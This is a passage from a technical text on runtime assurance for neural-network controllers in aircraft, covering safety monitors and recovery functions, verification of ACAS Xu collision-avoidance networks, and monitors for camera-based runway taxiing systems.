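The boundary has to allow for errors. In the dive, the true sink rate might be 105 m/s when the instruments show 100, and a heavily loaded aircraft might manage only 35 m/s² in the pull-up. The recovery then needs 210 metres instead of 175. If the terrain map could also be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor must take over at 230 metres. Most of the time the errors will be smaller, and the monitor will take control from the AI at a greater height than the recovery requires.

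Unneeded interventions interrupt the mission and can themselves cause harm. A boundary that is too cautious may also make the mission impossible if the aircraft has to fly close to terrain. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal mode and one for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. With an AI in control, the designers or the operator would have to make that choice.

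*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a way to give the AI more freedom without adding risk. The main controller may leave the region from which the backup can guarantee safety, but only if it first proposes a series of commands that leads back. The monitor simulates the series, and if the path is safe and ends inside the region, the aircraft carries out the first command and stores the rest. At the next step, the main controller must propose a new series. If the new series fails the check, the aircraft follows the stored commands back to the region, and the backup takes over permanently.

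This lets engineers use a backup with a small safe region, but it lengthens the in-flight calculations, since the monitor may have to simulate many steps ahead in every cycle. The main controller must also be able to plan ahead, so a network that produces only the next command would need a separate planner.

### Giving control back

Once the recovery function has taken over, the system needs a rule for returning control. If control returns as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, the AI may push it straight out again, and control will keep switching between the AI and the recovery function. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the path ahead is clear. Other systems wait for a fixed time or for a human to release them.

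Phan and colleagues found that researchers had done relatively little work on returning control to the neural network, and they propose two rules. Under the first, the monitor simulates the network flying the aircraft for a set number of steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another takeover in that time. Under the second, the monitor waits until the system is a chosen distance inside the boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the original switching rule still applies after the return. A bad choice would cause frequent switching, but the exact settings made little difference in their experiments.

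The Neural Simplex Architecture also tries to correct the network before it flies again. While the backup is in control, the network continues to produce commands, which are not executed. A training program simulates what each command would have done, penalises those that would have taken the system outside the recoverable set, and adjusts the network's weights.

Researchers tested the effect of penalizing unrecoverable commands by training networks to control a simulated upright rod, much like the one in the early Simplex prototype. For some networks, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and used the replacement as the training example. For others, they kept the unrecoverable command as the example and attached a large penalty. After a million training steps, they started each network from the same 1,000 random positions. Every network trained on the backup's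 replacements gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while the networks trained with penalties gave none. It seems that a network protected from its mistakes during training may never learn to avoid them, and may then depend on the monitor in service.

The main case studies were a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, not aircraft, and the method assumes that the system can observe its full state. Retraining in flight would also make any earlier evidence about how well the network performed or how often the monitor had to intervene out of date.

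### Learning when to switch

Engineers normally design the switching rule themselves. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) let a program learn it by trial and error in a simulator. The aircraft was a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a permitted area, and its recovery function cut the power and opened a parachute. At each step the program could continue the flight or release the parachute. It received a penalty of 1 for leaving the area and a smaller penalty, α, for using the parachute.

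The switching rule scores each choice with a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as the drone's velocity, the direction and distance to the edge of the area, and the wind. The team chose this over a neural network because the rule has to be easy to verify. An engineer can read the weights and see, for example, that flying fast towards the edge counts in favour of the parachute.

Training was awkward because opening the parachute ends the flight. Programs of this kind usually learn by occasionally trying random actions. If the program chose at random on 1 per cent of steps, and opened the parachute half of those times, fewer than one flight in a hundred would last 1,000 steps, so the team had to change how the program explored. The learned rule then consistently outperformed a hand-designed one in their experiments.

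But a learned rule of this sort does not guarantee safety, even if anyone can read it. Releasing the parachute always incurs a penalty of α, while continuing incurs a penalty of 1 only if the drone leaves the area. If α is 0.1, the best-scoring policy continues whenever the chance of leaving is below roughly 10 per cent. The rule based on the recoverable set would not allow that risk. A designer could combine the two by letting the learned rule switch early for a gentler recovery and keeping the proven boundary as the final limit.

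### When no safe state lasts

By definition, the recoverable set requires the aircraft to remain safe indefinitely. A car can do this by stopping, and a drone with rotors can land almost anywhere or come down under a parachute. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so the usual substitute, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is to circle repeatedly in clear air.

Circling is safe only while the drone has enough fuel left to land. If it has fuel for 40 minutes and needs 25 to reach a runway and land with its reserve intact, it can circle for 15 minutes. After that the drone is no longer recoverable, even though its circle has not changed. The monitor must therefore include the fuel level and the distance to a usable runway in the state it checks. The AI must also hand over while enough fuel remains for the recovery function to finish the flight.

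How designers word the limit also matters. Abate and colleagues explain that a monitor can enforce rules whose violation shows up within a finite time, but not a requirement that something good must eventually happen. A monitor cannot enforce "the aircraft must eventually land", because at any moment the aircraft could still land later, but it can check "the aircraft must land before its fuel falls below the reserve".

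On a runway, the recoverable set can shrink within seconds. An aircraft that touches down at 70 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 820 metres to stop. With less runway than that, it has to take off again, which also needs room. If there are positions and speeds from which it can neither stop nor take off, the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches them.

A pull-up that avoids a hillside may carry the aircraft out of its permitted area or towards other traffic. Some systems deal with the most urgent danger first, which is simple but may break another limit. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes a combined system that the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have built to avoid both the ground and other aircraft. A combined design can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

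An aeroplane's only lasting safe state is on the ground, and some recovery functions can now land it. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and small jets, can select an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land after the pilot becomes incapacitated. American and European authorities had approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO by September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). More than 2,500 aircraft carried the system by October, but it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

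That activation took place near Denver in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the system landed the aircraft safely while the two pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The landing shows that such a recovery can work outside a test programme, but a single case is little evidence of how often it would fail.

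Autoland is also much more complicated than a roll and a pull-up. The case for Simplex relied on the backup doing less than the main controller, so that engineers could verify it thoroughly on a limited budget. A recovery function that has to choose an airport, fly there and land gives up much of that advantage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* advises designers to settle whether a simpler controller could do the whole job before they add a monitor. If the backup can already fly the aircraft home and land it, the AI has to offer enough extra performance to justify supervising it.

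## Supervising learned collision avoidance

Auto GCAS can predict an impact from a map and the aircraft's own flight path because the ground does not move. Predicting a collision with another aircraft also depends on what that aircraft does next, since it may turn or change speed at any moment. Researchers often define a collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, but a monitor has to recognise the danger earlier, while there is still time to turn away.

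Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other on parallel paths 3,000 feet apart, each at 500 feet per second, or about 300 knots. They are 20,000 feet apart along the direction of flight. If both hold their course, they pass each other 20 seconds later, still 3,000 feet apart. If one turns gently towards the other, at 1.5 degrees per second, they come within about 300 feet. A turn twice as sharp could carry it about 4,800 feet sideways in the same 20 seconds. A monitor that allowed for such turns would have to intervene whenever the predicted gap was below about 5,000 feet, and most of those interventions would be unnecessary.

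Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that a collision-avoidance system can fail if the other aircraft is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision. Engineers must therefore include an assumption about how other aircraft behave when they specify the unsafe condition.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). ACAS X is a family of newer systems intended to succeed it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, its designers kept the familiar TCAS II advisories and cockpit displays, and they expect fewer unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and NASA's Ikhana drone carried it in successful flight tests in 2014. Approval of the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, was on the agenda of a September 2020 joint meeting between RTCA, an American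 standards body, and its European counterpart (RTCA, 2021).

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the system arrives at its advice on turns. The engineers do not write rules for particular situations. They build a model of how encounters develop, including the chance that the other aircraft will manoeuvre, and give each undesirable event a cost. A collision costs the most, but needless alerts have a cost too. A computer then works backwards from the end of an encounter, using a method called dynamic programming, and gives each possible advisory a score:

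Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here s is the current situation, a is an advisory and c is its immediate cost. The sum covers every situation s′ that might follow, weighted by its probability P. It assumes that the system chooses the best advisory a′ from then on. The best advisory is the one with the highest score.

To see how this limits needless alerts, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 5. If flying straight on carries a 2 per cent risk of collision and turning reduces it to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 20 points for flying on and 6 for turning, so the system advises a turn. If the risk of flying on is only 0.2 per cent, the expected penalty is 2 points, less than the penalty for an advisory alone, so the system issues no advisory.

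The engineers store the scores in a table. Each entry depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. Once a second, the aircraft looks up the scores and selects the best advisory. Because its sensors are imprecise, it looks up several situations that fit the measurements and weights their scores by how likely each situation is.

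The table is fixed before flight and is not a neural network. An inspector can read any entry and compare it with what the software does. The scores already include an assumption about other aircraft, expressed as a set of probabilities, so the table gives good advice on average but does not guarantee safety against every possible manoeuvre.

### Why researchers compressed the table

The full table for turns would need hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 600 million scores still took up more than 2 GB. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues looked for a version that would run on existing equipment. They judged anything under 120 MB to be small enough.

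Ordinary compression did not shrink the table enough. The team also tried decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes-or-no questions, but trees of up to 100 MB changed the best advisory in more than 6 per cent of situations. The team got better results with a neural network, which calculates the five scores from the seven quantities. The aircraft then needs to store only the network's weights, which took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of situations.

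The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a larger penalty for errors likely to change the order. It reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with an ordinary penalty.

A single large network took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. They then tested the table and successive versions of the networks in 10 million simulated encounters.

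| Measure | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Encounters in which the advised direction reverses | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks caused about a quarter more near-collisions than the table, partly because the table included a penalty that switched on abruptly, and networks reproduce abrupt changes badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it back to the networks' output. The final set had slightly fewer collisions than the table, but the difference was about 20 encounters in 10 million, too small to show that the networks are safer. A network can sometimes improve on the table that trained it because it estimates smoothly between stored situations, while the table uses the nearest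 one.

### What Reluplex proved

Simulation can test only some of the inputs a network accepts. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that can prove statements about all of them. Each unit in these networks has two states: it passes on its input if that is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. With every unit's state known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which established algorithms solve easily. But each network has 300 units and so 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex avoids trying them all by fixing a unit's state only when it has to. Katz and colleagues found that fixing about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

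To test a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds. The team tested ten properties on a prototype set of 45 networks. The table below gives six of the properties.

| Situation | Required output | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | True for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours, without the undecided cases |
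| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | True for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | True for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Undecided for the 1 network tested | Ran out of time |
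| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The other four properties held for every network tested, though checking one of them on a single network took 50 hours. The last failure listed was a real disagreement between the network and the original ACAS Xu table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

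The 35 failures of the second property had a different cause. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a turn may continue after the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the written requirement rather than the networks. A monitor enforcing that requirement would have intervened unnecessarily.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the property that inputs close to a known one receive the same answer. They proved it in 19 of 25 tests and found a counterexample in each of the other six. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small, so they did not claim its results were as certain as a strict mathematical proof.

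### From single answers to whole encounters

Each of these properties concerns the network's output for a single input. In an encounter, the system issues an advisory every second, and each advisory affects the situation in which the next is issued. Suppose a network advised left and right turns in alternate seconds while an intruder approached head-on. It would satisfy the third property in the table every time, because it would never report "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

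Conversely, researchers analysing another set of collision-avoidance networks found that small changes in the input changed some outputs, yet the aircraft never collided. A poor output may do no harm if the next few correct it.

Bak and Tran therefore analysed the prototype networks together with the motion of the aircraft, which engineers call closed-loop verification. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that is unsafe under such favourable conditions has little chance of being safe in real traffic.

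Their method works backwards from collisions. They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had a finite number of possible inputs, and then divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the program computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach the collision. It repeated this second by second. If it reached a starting point more than ten nautical miles from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path to a collision.

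The analysis usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding could have created a false collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft started to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but did not get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the networks turned it back into that path.

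A third collision seems to have resulted from how the direction to the intruder is represented. The direction is an angle between −180 and +180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind can have either value, although the two are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A few seconds before the collision, the angle jumped from one end to the other, and the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

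Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in earlier evaluations of the system, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch between aircraft flying at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

They did prove that the version with rounded inputs was safe for part of the operating range, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes on a large server. But airliners usually cruise more slowly than that, and the proof does not cover the original networks without the rounding. At slightly lower speeds, the program found collisions again.

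These results concern early prototype networks, not the standardised ACAS Xu table, and they do not settle whether the table would have led to some of the same collisions. They show that a network can pass most of a sensible list of checks and still steer one aircraft into another. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer have since proposed a method that connects existing proofs about controllers to neural networks, aiming to guarantee safety for encounters of any length.

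### Using the network only where it matches the table

The hybrid design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) uses the standardised table as the definition of a correct advisory, so engineers do not have to define a dangerous one. They only have to find where the network agrees with the table, which does not require predicting what another aircraft will do.

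Before flight, they divide the possible situations into small boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box B, they check that

advisories of the network in B ⊆ advisories of the table in B.

Within each box, the network may give only advisories that the table also gives there. A fast program called DeepPoly settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, then worked on the rest, which took 48 to 63 hours depending on the network.

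In flight, a conventional program determines which box the aircraft is in. If the network passed the check for that box, the aircraft uses it. Otherwise the aircraft uses a small extract of the original table, which the designers call the safety net. In the terms of runtime assurance, the program that finds the box is the safety monitor and the extract is the recovery function. The monitor does not need to examine the network's advisory, because the network never changes and the engineers have already checked how it behaves in each box.

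Damour and colleagues tested 304,000 boxes with the two aircraft at the same altitude. For each of two new network designs, storing the boxes that failed took about 4 kB of memory. At 24 bytes per box, that is roughly 170 boxes, or 0.06 per cent. Storing the failed boxes for the older prototype networks took 974 kB, which implies about 40,000 boxes, or 13 per cent. Damour and colleagues put the size of the original table at about 4 GB, which is higher than Julian's figure.

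However, the test covered only one pair of speeds: 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder. Covering every combination of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, so the team checked less than 1 per cent of them. If the same share failed at every speed, the failed boxes would take up less than 1 MB for the new networks but about 200 MB for the old ones, which is over Julian's limit of 120 MB, so the hybrid saves memory only if the network already copies the table very well.

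Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they considered them the worst case most of the time, with similar advisories for slower aircraft. Bak and Tran's results are a reason to be careful with that assumption. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved in about a minute that the prototype was safe with rounded inputs, but they found collisions when they let the speeds vary. In the collisions from their random simulations at equal altitude, the aircraft flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998.

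Agreement with the table also leaves the network some choice. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so the network has to match it. In the others, the corners of the box have different advisories, and the network may give any of them. If the network alternated between two of these advisories, the combination could be bad even though each is acceptable on its own. The team also built simulation tests that compare the hybrid with the table over whole encounters, which should reveal some such problems but cannot rule them all out.

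The networks copied the table least accurately at short range, where the scores of different advisories are close together. Overall accuracy hides this because about 95 per cent of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict". A network can therefore have a high average by being right at long range, where little is at stake. Checking each box separately prevents good results at long range from offsetting errors at short range.

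Researchers have continued to develop the hybrid design. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) explained how a developer might argue that the ACAS Xu networks meet a future industry standard, but warned that the standard was still a draft. In a talk, co-author Pagetti (2023) still listed the hybrid architecture and its verification as research topics, and described reducing memory from 4 GB to 3 MB.

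The German Aerospace Center has more recently used collision avoidance to work out how developers should define a network's operational design domain (ODD), EASA's term for the range of conditions in which it may operate. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues propose steps for deriving the permitted range and distribution of each network input from a description of the whole system. They tried the steps on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses networks for compression, and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task. They also observe that networks alone cannot compress the table without loss, and name the safety net as the proposed solution.

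A detailed ODD does not make a network safe, and Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives. But the detail still matters because every result so far applies only to a particular range of inputs. If engineers have verified a network at one pair of speeds and the ODD permits all speeds, the evidence covers only part of the ODD.

### Why keep the network at all

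To judge every advisory, a monitor would have to work out where the intruder might go, which advisories would come next, and whether any sequence of them could still prevent a collision. That is nearly all of the problem ACAS X addresses. If engineers could certify a program that solved it, they could let that program choose the advisories and leave out the neural network.

One reply is that a monitor can be useful without judging everything. It could enforce a few hard limits, such as a ban on turns that make a collision more likely. If r is the intruder's position relative to the aircraft and w is its relative velocity, then the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that moment are

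t = −(r · w)/|w|² and d = |r + tw|,

provided that both fly straight. A conventional program can easily calculate this before and after a proposed turn. In the case where the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path, such a check would probably have given a warning, because the intruder flew straight and the prediction would have been accurate.

In real traffic, this check has the same problem as with the two aircraft passing 3,000 feet apart. With a small safety margin it misses an intruder that turns, and with a large one it intervenes too often. It also needs a recovery function with at least a simple form of collision avoidance, because flying straight on is not always safe and the function has to choose a direction. Hard limits therefore protect well against gross errors, but they do not justify trusting every advisory that passes. The task was simpler for the detect-and-avoid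 monitor by Torens and colleagues, which checked the position data and left the avoidance to a pilot.

Saving memory is a better reason to keep the network. In the hybrid design, engineers do the difficult comparison on the ground, where they have the whole table and days of computing time. The aircraft carries only the networks and the list of boxes that failed. The objection is much weaker here because the monitor does not duplicate the AI in flight.

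The benefit depends on the cost of hardware, though. Damour and colleagues say that few memory devices large enough for the full table meet the requirements for aircraft equipment. If a manufacturer certified one, an aircraft could carry the full table and the networks would be unnecessary. Even now, the savings on hardware have to justify the work of getting the networks approved, including another two or three days of computation for one pair of speeds whenever someone retrains them.

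The third possible reason is better performance in routine encounters. Julian's final networks gave slightly fewer alerts than the table but reversed their advice somewhat more often, so the advantage is modest. The hybrid loses most of this advantage because the network may act only where it agrees with the table. To benefit from a better network, engineers would have to permit advisories that the table does not give, then find another way to tell which of those are safe.

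Bak and Tran suggest an approach that needs no monitor. If the aircraft rounds the inputs before they reach the network, the network behaves like a large table, and engineers can check it by running it on every possible rounded input. Rounding usually makes the advice slightly worse. The approach works only if the proof succeeds for the whole range in which the aircraft will fly, and it did not succeed for the prototype networks.

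The hybrid works because ACAS Xu already had a complete, standardised table before anyone trained a network. Developers would have no comparable reference for checking a network that learned collision avoidance directly from simulated encounters. They would have to rely on a few hard limits or prove that whole encounters are safe, and both approaches would again require assumptions about how other aircraft behave.

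## Monitoring an AI that interprets camera images

The collision-avoidance networks used positions measured by conventional sensors, and a monitor could use the same measurements. A network that interprets camera images produces the measurement itself, so a monitor can detect an error in it only if it has other information about the aircraft's position. If the network reports that the aircraft is two metres left of the runway centreline when it is really fifteen metres left, comparing the reported two metres with a limit won't reveal the error.

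For some tasks, a monitor can check the AI's output without using images. Runways do not move, so satellite navigation and a map give the aircraft's rough distance from the centreline. There is no such substitute for the camera when the task is to detect a glider that carries no radio equipment, or a deer on the runway.

### Four monitors for a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guided an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images, and the steering followed its estimate. According to Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, the project was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The runtime-assurance system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without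 stopping it unnecessarily, since an aircraft standing on a runway obstructs others.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Tracks the aircraft's offset from the centreline by adding up its velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Tracks the offset by adding up measured accelerations | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
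| Confidence | Judges whether the camera image resembles the network's training data | When deciding whether to resume after slowing or stopping |

The order of preference reflects how quickly errors grow. If the measured velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the estimated offset is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimate by only half a metre after ten seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover a short gap but not a long taxi. The computer-vision monitor detects the line directly, so its estimate does not drift, and the system uses it to correct the GPS monitor. The monitors are therefore not fully independent of each other or of the network's camera.

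A program called the contingency manager takes the best available estimate, predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now, and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Suppose the edge of the pavement is 8 metres to the side, the estimate could be wrong by 5 metres, and the aircraft is heading 10 degrees towards the edge. At 10 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop and moves 4.3 metres sideways in that distance. Adding the 5-metre error gives 9.3 metres, which is more than 8, so the aircraft has to halt. An aircraft already down to 5 m/s would move only 1.1 metres sideways and could continue. Slowing down early also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some stops.

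To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. He doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of unneeded interventions, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

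The GPS monitor has one advantage that does not depend on these tests. It tracks the aircraft rather than the network, so it works the same way whether bad training, a dirty lens or a software fault sends the aircraft towards the edge. Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could here because the runway is mapped and the aircraft can stop. A rough position is also enough to keep the wheels on the pavement, even if following the centreline closely requires the camera.

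### NASA's rules for a centreline tracker

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and their partners have studied a similar system whose monitors depend much more on the network's own output. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller then steers the aircraft. All the tests took place in the X-Plane flight simulator.

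*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, combines two tools. SYSAI analyses the system before it goes into service. It builds a statistical model from simulated taxi runs and uses the model to choose the next run, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It has to be selective because each run takes about three minutes, which limits one simulator to fewer than 500 a day. R2U2 is a conventional program that runs on the aircraft and checks written rules about how signals behave over time, typically once or ten times a second. It can also operate the RTA switch.

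In one experiment, SYSAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, in clear conditions at nine in the morning. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50. Starting to the left of the line worked much better than starting to the right. SYSAI uses such runs to estimate a region of safe starting positions, and R2U2 can check that the aircraft is inside it before the run begins.

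*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) lists 28 rules for R2U2. The table groups them by what they check and where the data comes from.

| What the rules check | Example | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the run | The aircraft is close to the expected starting point | Navigation system and network |
| The network's output | The estimates do not jump about or stay frozen | Network |
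| The aircraft's path | An aircraft near the right edge does not keep heading right for more than 10 seconds | Network |
| Operating conditions | The time is between 9:00 and 14:30 | Clock, runway identifier, camera |
| The camera | The image is not too dark, too bright, blurred or blocked | Camera |
| The switching itself | Control does not keep passing back and forth | Monitor |

The right-hand column shows that the rules can miss an error when the network's estimate looks normal. Suppose the aircraft drifts 12 metres to the right while the network's estimate of its offset stays near zero, with the usual small fluctuations. The estimate is within its limits and neither jumps nor freezes, so it passes those checks. The rule about the right edge does not help, because it uses the same estimate. The navigation system could reveal the error, but after the start the rules use it only to check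 the aircraft's speed along the runway. It would be simple to add a continuous comparison between the estimate and the navigation data, though He and Schumann do not treat that data as verified.

Rules about behaviour over time also need a delay, because a brief error seldom matters and reacting to each one would cause many false alarms. One rule in the 2022 study raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts for about ten seconds. Another limits the taxiing speed to 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft with a 10-degree heading error would move nearly 9 metres (28 feet) sideways before the alarm. This would use up most of the 40-foot limit if the aircraft started on the centreline, and would take it past the limit if it was already well to that side.

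Engineers can derive such limits instead of choosing them by judgement. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) replaces the vision network with a simplified model, which can cover either the worst case or a range of probabilities. A verification program then computes which outputs would keep the whole system safe, and the monitor checks whether the real network's outputs are among them. This clearly connects the limits to safety, provided the simplified model is accurate.

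### Afternoon shadows and dirt on the lens

SYSAI also showed that the tracker worked only in a narrow range of conditions. The network's training images were all taken at nine in the morning. Earlier than that, the runway looked darker and the tracker did worse. By three in the afternoon, the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway and the tracker effectively stopped working.

The rule that allows taxiing only between 9:00 and 14:30 came from this analysis. It seems to allow taxiing too late, since He and Schumann report that performance falls after 14:00, and in the 2022 study it was satisfactory only until about 13:00. The time of day is also an indirect measure of the light. On an overcast afternoon there may be no shadow, and shadows at noon are longer in winter than in summer. The rule could be wrong even though R2U2 would apply it correctly in every case.

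The researchers also simulated camera faults: images that were too dark or too bright, a fogged lens, and dirt, which they represented as a black square. The network still worked with the dirt in most positions. But dirt near the horizon could make the tracker fail, as could dirt near the front wheel, where the network probably finds the painted line.

A monitor that rejected every dirty image would therefore cause many unneeded interventions. He and colleagues designed one that uses SYSAI's map of the sensitive areas:

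1. A conventional program finds blocked parts of the image.
2. A second program compares them with the map and calculates a risk score.
3. R2U2 checks whether a high score persists and whether something else could explain it, such as darkness.
4. The RTA switch receives the result, together with those of the other monitors.

The system can switch to another network before resorting to a conventional backup. The NASA team had two networks for the same task, one that performed better overall and one that was less sensitive to dirt. The system switches to the second when dirt covers a critical area. In a shorter version of the paper from 2023, He and Schumann give a similar rule for blurred images, under which the system may change networks after 11:00 if the image has been too blurred for 10 seconds and the replacement has not been active in the last 20 seconds. Both delays prevent rapid switching,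 but at 5 m/s the aircraft travels 50 metres during the 10-second wait.

He and Schumann overstate what R2U2 can do when they say it provides an assured result that the newly activated network performs safely, even though that network is unassured. Engineers can verify that R2U2 applies its rules correctly, but the map of where each network works well is a statistical estimate from a simulator. The rules can also contain mistakes. The description of one rule calls for switching to the first network when it is already active. Only a backup that needs neither network avoids the problem, and the 2022 study suggests stopping the aircraft or steering by dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction.

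The two studies show which faults make the tracker fail, but they do not measure how many of those failures R2U2 catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The dirt monitor should catch a dark, lasting patch in an area that SYSAI marked as sensitive. The researchers did not test raindrops that distort the image without darkening it, and the monitor might miss them because it looks for blocked areas.

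### Recognising unfamiliar images

Engineers cannot write a rule for every kind of shadow, raindrop or reflection, so a more general approach is to detect any image that differs from the training data. The confidence monitor in the taxiing demonstration is meant to do this, and NASA's list includes a rule that the network should stay within the range of its training.

One common method uses the numbers that the network calculates internally before it produces an answer. Engineers record these numbers for the training images and find their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. A new image that produces the numbers z gets the score

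d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The score, d, is the distance from the average, measured against the normal spread. The monitor rejects an image if d is above a threshold. Another method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images. The network should reconstruct images like those in its training data well and others badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

Such a monitor is hard to certify because the second network is a learned component, with the same certification problems as the first. Engineers can use the usual methods to verify the few lines of code that calculate d, but this would show only that the code calculates d correctly. It would not show that a high d means danger or a low d means safety, because z comes from the unassured network and the threshold comes from data.

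An image's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably predict whether the network will misread it. Fresh paint on a runway might score high for unfamiliarity without affecting the network's estimate, while a small piece of dirt near the horizon changes few pixels but can cause a failure. If the camera takes ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row helps less than one might expect, because consecutive images are nearly identical and the monitor tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

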